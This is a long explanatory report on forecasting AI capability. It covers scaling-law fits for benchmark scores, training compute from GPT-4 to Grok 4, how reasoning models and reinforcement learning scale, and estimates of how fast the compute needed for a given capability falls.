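The newest methods have much smaller errors, partly because they set themselves easier problems. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that benchmark scores are predictable after all if everything except scale stays the same. Their team at Apple ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and fitted a direct law much like OpenAI's:

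−ln(Q) = A / C^α

Q is the score on a benchmark, rescaled where necessary so that guessing scores zero. The team fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and tested it on runs up to 6.7 times larger. Its predictions for twelve benchmarks were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points, or 4.7% of the actual score. The error was 0.5 points on SciQ, which contains science questions, and 5.6 points on GSM8K, which contains school math problems.

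The team also compared the direct law with the two-stage method, which Meta had used for its Llama 3 models. The direct law had an average relative error of 2.0%, while two versions of the two-stage method had errors of 6.4% and 6.7%. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the larger errors to the second stage, where any error in the predicted loss can grow. A closer fit again did not guarantee a better prediction. On one benchmark, the two-stage method fitted the smaller models better than a more flexible direct formula did, but predicted the larger ones worse.

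These results contradict Lourie's less than they seem to. The Apple team used a single training recipe and well-known benchmarks, and it left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance because scores that low were too noisy. Its fits became reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differed by task. A factor of 6.7 is also small next to the factor of about 70 that Ord gives for the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

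In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a small neural network instead of a formula to predict benchmark scores. They trained it on 9,504 accuracy curves, one for each of 66 tasks in each of 144 public training runs. For a new run, the network predicts the scores for the last 80% of training from the scores for the first 20% and the probability that the model being trained assigns to each token in a sample of text. Its mean absolute error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-curve that maps loss to score.

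Hu and colleagues gave the S-curve the model's true future loss, which no real forecaster would have, but only the network was given data from the start of the run it was predicting. That early data seems to matter a lot. On MMLU, a version of the network given no loss data had an error of 2.1 points, barely more than the full version's 2.0.

Errors of this size are also less impressive than they sound, because many of these scores vary little. Always predicting the average score from the training data gave an error of 3.9 points on MMLU, and the S-curve was only slightly better, at 3.6. On HellaSwag, where models choose the most sensible ending for a short passage, the network's error was 0.5 points, compared with 4.0 for the S-curve.

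The network did well on unfamiliar kinds of models, including one that wasn't a pure Transformer. The S-curve's errors were about four times larger on those models than on new runs of familiar ones. The network's uncertainty estimates were also reasonable, since 77.6% of the true scores fell within ranges that should have contained 80%. But it needs the first fifth of a run to predict the rest, so a company can't use it to decide whether to start one.

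Averaging loss over all tokens discards information that could help predict benchmark scores. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a model predicts each next token in an expert's written solution, for example by how often the expert's token is among the model's top five predictions. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict much of someone else's solution, so this gives a signal of progress before the benchmark score rises above zero. The paper defines 80 such measures, which differ in what they count and how they weight tokens.

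A combination of these measures ranked 18 reasoning models on six hard benchmarks with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. The correlation was only 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. The team held out these benchmarks, so the result tests whether the method works on new tasks.

For forecasting over time, Patel and colleagues used a single training run of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They fitted curves to its first 80,000 training steps and predicted its scores after 1.4 million, about 18 times as much training. The average error over ten benchmarks was less than half that of the alternatives, but it was very uneven:

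| Benchmark | Error using expert solutions (points) | Error using loss (points) | Error using compute (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| ARC Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average of all ten | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The new method was the most accurate on five of the ten benchmarks. A forecaster would have had no obvious way to know in advance that the compute-based prediction would be exactly right on OpenBookQA but off by 10 points on HellaSwag. The evidence also comes from one run of one model, and all ten benchmarks are multiple-choice tests that don't require long reasoning. The team hasn't shown that it can forecast scores on the hard reasoning benchmarks it used for the rankings.

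### Why good fits go out of date

All of these forecasts assume that the relationship between compute and scores stays the same, but it often changes, partly because training data differs. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, trained two series of models with the same architecture on the same sources of text, mixed in different proportions. With equal compute, the two series got different scores on HellaSwag and BIG-Bench Hard. The team also found that public models with equal loss could score differently. In a more extreme case from the Apple experiments, models trained only on general web text stayed at chance on code and math however much compute they had.

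Post-training moves scores even further, since it can greatly improve a model's answers while adding little to its training compute. To account for this, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate how high a model can score with a given amount of pretraining compute and the best post-training in common use, rather than what a typical model will score. They used results for thousands of open models on six benchmarks to fit an S-curve that 98% of models at each level of compute should fall below.

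They then checked whether a curve fitted to models from one period still worked for models from the next. On average, the share of newer models below the curve was 2.2 percentage points away from the intended 98%, compared with 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored compute. These figures measure how many models beat the curve, not by how much. Since only 2% of models should beat it, an error of 2.2 points could mean that about twice as many did. The test covered only amounts of compute that both periods had in common, so it shows that the curves last over time but not that they can be extended to bigger models.

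Four of the six benchmarks were stable by this measure. When Zhang and colleagues tested another 2,400 models, some released as late as March 2026, the old curves were still above the best scores on most tasks. Math was the main exception. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the estimated upper limit on scores for a set of hard math problems rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Some of the increase comes from extra compute, because newer models of a given size often train on more text, but a forecast based on the early math scores would still have been far too low.

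Contamination, when test questions or close copies end up in the training data, can also raise scores without a matching gain in ability. A milder version is training on the type of question a benchmark uses, which is legitimate but still makes new models look better than old ones with the same compute. The same team looked for contamination by comparing results on AIME 2025, a math contest from February 2025, with those on an older set of math problems. Across 90 models, those released after the contest did slightly better on it than their older-problem scores would predict, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.15). The test can't rule out a modest effect or detect contamination of the older problems, which all of the models could have seen.

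The fits are also weaker on benchmarks that models have nearly saturated, because scores bunched near the top no longer determine the shape of the S-curve. Some benchmarks also contain wrong or ambiguous answers, which puts the real ceiling below 100%. Cai and colleagues recount that the Open LLM Leaderboard, the public ranking that supplied much of this data, had to switch to harder tests because models had saturated the first set. Forecasters then had to start again with a short record of results, despite having years of data from the earlier tests.

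### Which abilities come next?

Every method so far needs an existing test, and nearly all need some models that do better than chance on it. A new ability may have neither. OpenAI has described its own large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further, arguing in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that pretraining loss is the best single measure of how AI is advancing. He listed the abilities that had appeared in OpenAI's models as their loss fell, from fluent conversation in GPT-3.5 to what he called transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics in the latest models. But he wrote that it was "not at all clear a priori" that those abilities would appear at those levels of loss.

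He had reason to play this down, since he was proposing that AI companies agree on safety limits based partly on loss, and such limits would be easier to set if everyone knew which abilities to expect at each level of loss. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki also acknowledged in the post that loss doesn't correspond to any particular task and misses the large gains from having models reason step by step before they answer, so even a reliable table matching losses to abilities would be incomplete.

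*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would fall where on OpenAI's chart. He can't be sure of that, but OpenAI, which had the loss curve, the models and the strongest motive to make such a prediction, doesn't claim to have made one.

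Pachocki expects more abilities of this kind as loss keeps falling. But he said OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

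## What did developers scale after GPT-4?

For more than two years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. They still improved a great deal because developers found better methods and new things to spend computing power on. From late 2024, the most important of these was a kind of post-training that teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering.

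### Training compute from GPT-4 to Grok 4

OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's training compute, but the hardware gives a rough idea. Transformer, a news site about AI, cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI used around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform at most about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and large runs manage only part of that. If the chips averaged a third of their top speed for 95 days, the total was

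25,000 chips × 8.2 million seconds × 1.04 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI has the same figure in its database, from the same kind of calculation. Its estimates for some later models are:

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1x |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.8x |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.7x |
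| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.8x |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 22x |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ (disputed) | 3x |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 24x |

Some of these compute estimates are much firmer than others. Meta published the parameter and token counts for Llama 3.1, so anyone can calculate its training compute with the standard formula. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Epoch estimated compute from benchmark scores, using curves fitted to models whose compute it knew. When Epoch tested this approach on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. They will also be too high for a developer with unusually good training methods, which is a problem for anyone trying to separate the effects of compute and algorithms. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, there is some separate evidence from Anthropic's chief executive,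 Dario Amodei, who said it cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. That fits a training run not much bigger than GPT-4's.

The GPT-4.5 figure is probably too low. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the company was "aiming for another 10x jump" and had to spread the run over several clusters because no single one was big enough. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-4.5's pretraining cost very roughly $200 million. Epoch also estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of $490 million. At the same price per operation, $200 million would buy 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about ten times GPT-4's compute.

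xAI's Grok 3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at over 10²⁶ FLOP. Its training compute was almost exactly on trend. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020. At that rate, it would have grown 22x in the 23 months between GPT-4 and Grok 3.

But the largest models weren't clearly the best. Grok 3 used about 13 times as much compute as Claude 3.5 Sonnet by these estimates, yet Epoch AI judged it only somewhat better than the leading models of the time in an early-2025 newsletter. Epoch attributed this to xAI having weaker methods than OpenAI or Anthropic. Grok 3 was far better than xAI's Grok 2, which used a tenth to a fifteenth as much compute, although some of that improvement came from xAI catching up on methods.

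A forecaster in 2023 could have predicted the size of the largest training run in 2025 well by extrapolating, but would have been wrong to assume that the largest run would produce the best model.

### Why most models stayed near GPT-4's budget

One reason was a shortage of chips. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs (the chips used for AI) at the start of 2025, and that a 10²⁷ FLOP training run would need at least 200,000. It would probably have used about half the company's chips for three months. Josh You called that "pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI also needed chips to serve its users and run experiments. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users.

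Buying more chips takes a lot of money up front. A training run lasts a few months but the chips last for years, so a run that uses $300 million worth of chip time needs a cluster that costs $3 billion or more, Epoch AI estimates. Companies without their own data centers had to persuade a partner to pay for one. Even xAI, which built unusually quickly, needed four months to get 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running.

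Developers also had a reason to delay long training runs. When methods keep improving, the same run produces a better model if it starts later. At the fast end of Epoch's estimates, efficiency doubles every five months, so a developer gains as much by waiting 17 months as by using ten times more compute. In the meantime, it can use its chips to test methods rather than spend months training with ones that will soon be out of date.

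These are good reasons for a pause, and a similar one followed GPT-3, so the Epoch newsletter expected this one to end in 2025, with new models from the leading companies using more than ten times GPT-4's compute. But by September 2025, most state-of-the-art models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had still used less than three times GPT-4's compute, according to Epoch AI. The chips were arriving, but developers had found a cheaper way to improve their models.

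### How reasoning models work

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. A reasoning model starts as an ordinary pretrained model. Its developers then train it with reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check, such as math questions with known answers or coding tasks with tests.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use a typical setup. In each step, the model makes 16 attempts at each of 48 math problems. A program marks every attempt, and the training algorithm compares each mark with the average for that problem. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The algorithm then makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the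 wrong attempts less likely. (Most versions also rescale the advantages first.)

If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need a steady supply of problems that are neither too easy nor too hard. Khatri and colleagues got better results when they permanently dropped each problem once the model solved it at least 90% of the time.

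Nobody has to write out the correct reasoning for this part of the training, since the reward depends only on the final answer. Habits that raise the success rate, such as checking a result or trying a different approach after getting stuck, become more common. These habits use tokens, so the model's chains of reasoning tend to get longer. Khatri and colleagues limited them to 12,288 tokens in most experiments, plus 2,048 for the written solution, because uncontrolled growth in length makes training slow and unstable.

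Checking an answer takes little compute, but generating attempts and training on them takes a lot. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token it predicts, whereas here it may write up to 14,336 tokens to get a single score.

The finished model also uses more inference compute, because it reasons at length when answering users. In Epoch's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens with "extended thinking" turned on, and compute per answer rises at least in proportion. With answers ten times longer, the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model from earlier would use as much compute for inference as for pretraining after 300 million answers instead of three billion.

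Early results justified the expense. On Codeforces, a competitive programming site, the preview version of o1 reached the 62nd percentile of human competitors, compared with the 11th for GPT-4o, according to *Reasoning models beginning with OpenAI’s o1 and DeepSeek’s R1 transformed the industry*.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Each previous GPT generation used around 100 times more training compute than the one before. But GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, very likely used less than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier.

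OpenAI bet heavily on pretraining with GPT-4.5, but many people found the model disappointing, and some took it as a sign that scaling had reached its limit. You believes that OpenAI itself considered it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. Yet it was about as good as expected for its compute. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow drew a trend through Meta's eight Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the trend predicts for a model with ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. It was also expensive to use, at 15 times GPT-4o's price per input token and 10 times its price per output token.

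Post-training gave developers more improvement for their money than pretraining did. Until 2024, they typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that new reasoning techniques achieved the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a model that had needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training now needed only $20 million of pretraining, with the same amount of post-training.

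OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5 and got an even better model, but Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Reinforcement learning requires suitable problems and a lot of trial and error, which is slower and more expensive on a large model. Meanwhile, Anthropic was ahead on coding, and the public had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. So OpenAI pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. Epoch is inferring OpenAI's reasons from outside, but its account fits the timing well.

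OpenAI's spending on research compute, which includes experiments as well as final training runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run used less.

Post-training was attractive partly because it started from such a small base. Epoch cites one estimate that developers could scale up reasoning training tenfold every four months. If post-training starts at 1% of pretraining and pretraining stays the same, the totals go like this:

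| Months | Pretraining | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| 4 | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 12 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

The first tenfold increase adds only 9% to total training compute, so it would hardly show on a chart. The third multiplies the total by 5.5. Epoch estimated that growth this fast could last not much more than a year. It expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

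Nobody outside OpenAI can check that, because developers of closed models have disclosed almost nothing about training compute in 2026. In September, Epoch AI's website still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, though it was more than a year old. If compute had kept growing 5x a year from GPT-4, the largest run would have used about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then, 12 times Grok 4's total. Growth may have slowed, or companies may have stopped disclosing how much compute they use. Even the Grok 4 figure relies on public statements from xAI that Epoch AI describes as often vague.

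Estimates of how much computing power went into closed 2026 models are little more than guesswork. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 probably took 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would be about 60 times GPT-4's figure. Epoch AI has started to estimate how much computing capacity each top developer uses in total (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026), but these totals don't show how much went into any one model.

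The pretraining losses that OpenAI published in November are indirect evidence of what it scaled. Mowshowitz points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then began to fall again with GPT-5.3. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. That may be too strong, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its chart may not correct for the change. Pretraining may also have improved without lowering the loss, since a developer can use better methods to reach the same loss with a smaller and cheaper model. The later fall could come from more compute, better methods or both.

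### Is this a new method or more hardware?

OpenAI made o1 much better than GPT-4o without much more training compute, which looks like a clear case of algorithmic progress. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg tried to measure the gain by estimating how much more pretraining a non-reasoning model would have needed to match o1.

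Researchers fitted an S-curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's non-reasoning models. They then found the compute at which the curve reaches a reasoning model's score and divided it by the compute of that model's probable base model. For o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the ratio was about 9. Based on Epoch's estimate of GPT-4o's compute, OpenAI would have needed a pretraining run of around 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to get the same score without reasoning.

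Estimates for other models and for two math benchmarks were mostly between 1x and 100x, with a central value around 10x. Ho and Berg think this gain is plausibly bigger than the Transformer's, at least on these benchmarks.

The true uncertainty is even wider than that range. Ho and Berg had to guess which models were built on which. The pairing of o3 with GPT-4o is the least certain, since OpenAI may have started from GPT-4.1 instead. Their curve also ignores improvements in pretraining methods. If newer models scored higher partly because of better methods, the curve overstates the effect of compute, and the estimate of what reasoning added is too low.

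The gain also depends on how long the model is allowed to think. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Ho and Berg could separate the effect of training from that of longer thinking. They found that the two contributed about equally. For a total gain of 10x, that would mean roughly 3.2x each, because the gains multiply. Only the gain from training works like a normal efficiency gain, because the developer trains the model once, whereas longer thinking uses extra compute for every answer.

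Reasoning helped most on tasks with checkable answers. Ho and Berg found that reasoning models did no better than their ordinary counterparts on about 10% of the benchmarks they looked at, but scored over 5 percentage points higher on most of the rest. Reasoning models improved little on a test of creative writing or on GeoBench, which asks a model to guess where a photo was taken. But they beat GPT-4.5 on a test of open-ended, creative answers, even though GPT-4.5 was known for good writing and probably had more training compute.

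By contrast, OpenAI reported using ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1. In *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), a review published by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, the author guesses that most of the improvement came from this increase. This was hardware scaling, applied to a stage of training that had barely existed a year before. Khatri and colleagues report a similar increase in compute from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

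The total compute used for reasoning training is unclear. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model, needed only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Ho and Berg assume that even o3 most likely took less than 20% more compute than its base model. Redwood's author guesses that o3's reinforcement learning used about as much chip time as GPT-4's entire pretraining run. If he is right, part of o3's gain that Ho and Berg attribute to the algorithm came from more compute.

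So reasoning is best described as a method that gave developers new ways to use compute. OpenAI had to discover the method, which at first improved results with little extra training compute. Developers could then get further gains from more reinforcement learning and longer answers. The usual conventions would credit the 10x to algorithms and everything after it to compute, but the extra compute would have achieved far less without the method, which would not have advanced past o1 without that compute.

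Data also blurs the line between computing power and algorithms. According to the Redwood review, the main limit on reinforcement learning in May 2025 was the supply of environments, which are tasks with a way to score them. If a company's researchers write a program that generates environments, that resembles algorithmic progress. If the company runs a model to generate them, that is arguably training compute. If it pays thousands of people to write them by hand, it is buying data, and it can keep buying more without any new ideas.

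### How far does reinforcement learning scale?

Pretraining loss follows a power law, but Khatri and colleagues found that an S-curve described reinforcement learning better. Their measure is the pass rate, the average share of attempts that succeed on problems held out from training. With C as the compute spent on reinforcement learning, the formula is

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

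R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling that training approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. As an example, take a starting rate of 25%, a ceiling of 61% and B = 2:

| Compute relative to C_mid | Pass rate | Gain from the last doubling (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25x | 27.1% | |
| 0.5x | 32.2% | 5.1 |
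| 1x | 43.0% | 10.8 |
| 2x | 53.8% | 10.8 |
| 4x | 58.9% | 5.1 |
| 8x | 60.4% | 1.6 |

Beyond this point, unlimited compute would add less than one more point.

But the ceiling depends on the recipe. In one comparison, just storing more digits in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. Longer chains of reasoning and larger batches slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and beat the final result of a model with 8 billion parameters using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Other choices, such as how to rescale the advantages, mostly affected how quickly training approached the ceiling. Some methods that looked better in short runs ended up worse in long ones, so a developer who picks a recipe from short tests without fitting a curve may pick the wrong one.

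The team combined its best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and tested whether its progress was predictable. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000, and the actual results followed it closely. On the larger model, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours remained accurate up to 45,000.

This is an advance for a part of training that had been mostly guesswork, but the forecasts extend only two or three times beyond the data, while OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss extended 10,000 times beyond its data. The runs were also small by industry standards. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million GPU-hours in total (on an older type of chip). The held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems. Scores on a separate math contest also rose, but the team didn't try to predict how far the skills would carry over to other kinds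 of work.

Most runs end long before the curve flattens, so other researchers have used a simpler formula in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), both formulas fitted the data almost perfectly, with an average R² above 0.99. Both reliably forecast math results at up to twice the compute, but were less reliable for coding and planning.

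The example in the table shows why they are hard to tell apart. A forecaster who saw only the two middle doublings would find a gain of 10.8 points from each and could reasonably expect the same from the next, but the actual gain would be 5.1. The straight line must eventually fail because no pass rate can exceed 100%, but the forecaster can't tell where from data in the middle of the curve. Even a well-measured ceiling applies only to one model, one set of problems and one recipe, and developers keep changing all three.

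### Did progress speed up?

If reasoning gave developers a new and cheap way to improve their models, general measures of progress should have risen faster. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* found that the frontier score on the ECI rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterward. METR's time horizon started growing 40% faster in October 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more carefully on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of math benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual tasks. For each measure, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a finite date. To score the curves on their forecasts rather than their fit in hindsight, it fitted each one to the data up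 to a certain point, predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated this.

On three of the four measures, a single straight line described progress less accurately than other trends did. The most accurate across those three was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch is confident that progress sped up but not about the exact rate. Nobody could have drawn the line for reasoning models before o1 came out, and a forecaster who extended the old trend in early 2024 would have predicted too little progress.

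The speed-up roughly coincides with the turn to reasoning models. METR's measure accelerated a month after o1's preview, but the ECI accelerated five months before it, when no reasoning model was on the market. Such dates are imprecise because there are so few leading models to plot, but the ECI's earlier change leaves room for other causes. Epoch also can't separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of longer answers, because developers adopted both within the same few months. Slower growth in training compute clearly didn't prevent the speed-up, since most of the best models of this period used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4.

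The three measures that sped up are heavily weighted towards programming and math, where programs can check answers and developers have concentrated their efforts. Progress in other fields may not have accelerated as much.

On WeirdML V2, the single straight line fit the results best. Epoch suggests this is because the test allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. If so, even progress in programming sped up mainly in the settings developers trained for. But the index includes only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change of pace could easily have gone undetected.

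## How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall?

Developers got much more capability from the same amount of compute after GPT-4, but how much more is uncertain. The main estimates of software progress in language models range from about 3x to about 60x a year. At 3x, reaching a given capability takes a third as much training compute as it did the year before.

That range is even wider than it looks, because the factor compounds. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023. If the requirement fell 3x a year, a developer could have trained an equally good model in March 2026 with 2 × 10²⁵ / 3³, or about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. At 10x a year, 2 × 10²² FLOP would have been enough. The table converts this into A100s (the chips that OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4) running for the same 95 days, and into the size of a model with 20 training tokens per parameter:

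| Annual fall | Compute needed in March 2026 | Hardware | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 7 × 10²³ FLOP | about 930 chips for 95 days | 79 billion parameters |
| 10x | 2 × 10²² FLOP | 25 chips for 95 days | 13 billion parameters |
| 60x | 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1 chip for 11 days | 0.9 billion parameters |

The last row is hard to believe. The 60x figure is an average over several capability levels, and near GPT-4's level the same data gives about 9x.

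### Fixing the capability and tracking the compute

The simplest way to measure software progress is to pick a benchmark score and track how the minimum compute needed to reach it falls over time. If the first model to reach the score used 10²⁵ FLOP and another matched it a year later with 10²⁴, the requirement fell tenfold.

Aaron Scher did this for models from 2023 to 2025 in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI.) He took training compute from Epoch AI's estimates and capability from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each minimum score, he listed the models that reached it and kept only those that had used less training compute than every earlier model on the list. He then fitted a straight line to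 the logarithm of their compute against release date. The slope of the line gives the annual fall:

| Minimum score | Models on the line | Annual fall in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16x |
| 10 | 3 | 70x |
| 15 | 6 | 11x |
| 20 | 8 | 9x |
| 25 | 7 | 210x |
| 30 | 5 | 17x |
| 35 | 5 | 26x |
| 40 | 6 | 16x |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000x |
| 50 | 2 | 2x |
| 55 | 2 | 11x |
| 60 | 2 | 6x |

Scher averaged the slopes on a log scale, using weights he chose and leaving out the top three levels. This gave 57x a year, which he rounded to 60x. The median slope across all twelve levels was 16x a year.

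The figure of 30,000x a year isn't a real rate of progress. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to score 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with far less compute. Training didn't become ten times more efficient in that week. Anthropic already had better software than xAI, and the method counted this difference between the two companies as a change over time. Without the 45-point level, Scher's weighted average drops from 57x to about 25x.

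The method is also sensitive to errors in the compute data. It keeps whichever model used the least compute, so a model whose compute Epoch underestimated is likely to end up on the line. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a rate of about 200x because a couple of compute estimates were wrong.

Ho and colleagues tried a similar method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using narrow bands of capability instead of minimum scores. Their estimates ranged from 2x to 400x a year, with a median of about 10x. They put these estimates in an appendix because they considered the method unreliable. Scher didn't find this reason convincing, since the analysis Ho and colleagues preferred used even fewer models.

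### Fitting a formula to many models

The alternative is to fit a formula that relates capability to compute and date. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from the Chinchilla formula for loss and let each parameter and token count for more every year:

L = E + A/(N × e^(pt))^a + B/(D × e^(qt))^b

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and p and q are the annual growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency, respectively. The other letters mean the same as before. Because compute is about 6 × N × D, software improvements alone make effective compute grow at a rate of p + q per year, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 / (p + q) years.

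The team collected loss figures for about 231 models released between 2012 and 2023, all measured on the same few text datasets. They compared around 90 versions of the formula by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss. In their preferred version, the compute requirement halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a 2.7x fall per year, usually rounded to 3x, with an interval of 1.8x to 6.3x. According to Epoch AI, a later calculation with updated data widened that interval to between 1.5x and 64x.

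From 2014 to 2023, this rate compounds to about 22,000x. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so compute accounts for slightly under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute on a log scale. But Ho and colleagues warned that they couldn't find an efficiency gain of even 10,000x between any two models in their data. The 22,000x figure comes entirely from extending the fitted trend.

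A fit like this has trouble telling compute and software apart, because developers usually adopted better methods and bigger training runs at the same time. The 2025 *Rosetta Stone* paper tackles this in two steps. It assumes that

C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is capability, F is training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is software quality. Meta trained each generation of its Llama models in several sizes with the same methods and data, so within a generation only compute varies, and the differences in capability give k. The average over three generations was 0.168. With k known, the team could calculate b for every other model, and found that among the most capable models it rose by 0.297 a year. Getting that improvement from compute alone would mean raising ln(F) by 0.297 / 0.168 = 1.77, which multiplies compute by e^1.77, or about 6.

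The weak point is k, which comes from just twelve models. Estimating k from Llama 2 alone gives a rate of 4x a year, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20x. Extra compute improved capability less in the Llama 3.1 generation, so the calculation attributes more of the industry's progress to software. The team couldn't explain why Llama 3.1 was different.

They also estimated k from all models at once, which gave a lower rate of 3.5x a year for the most efficient models, with a 95% interval from 2.6x to 4.8x. This is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better software, so the fit attributes some of the software gains to compute. When they fitted compute and release date together in one regression, the rate was 20x a year, with an interval from 7x to 40x.

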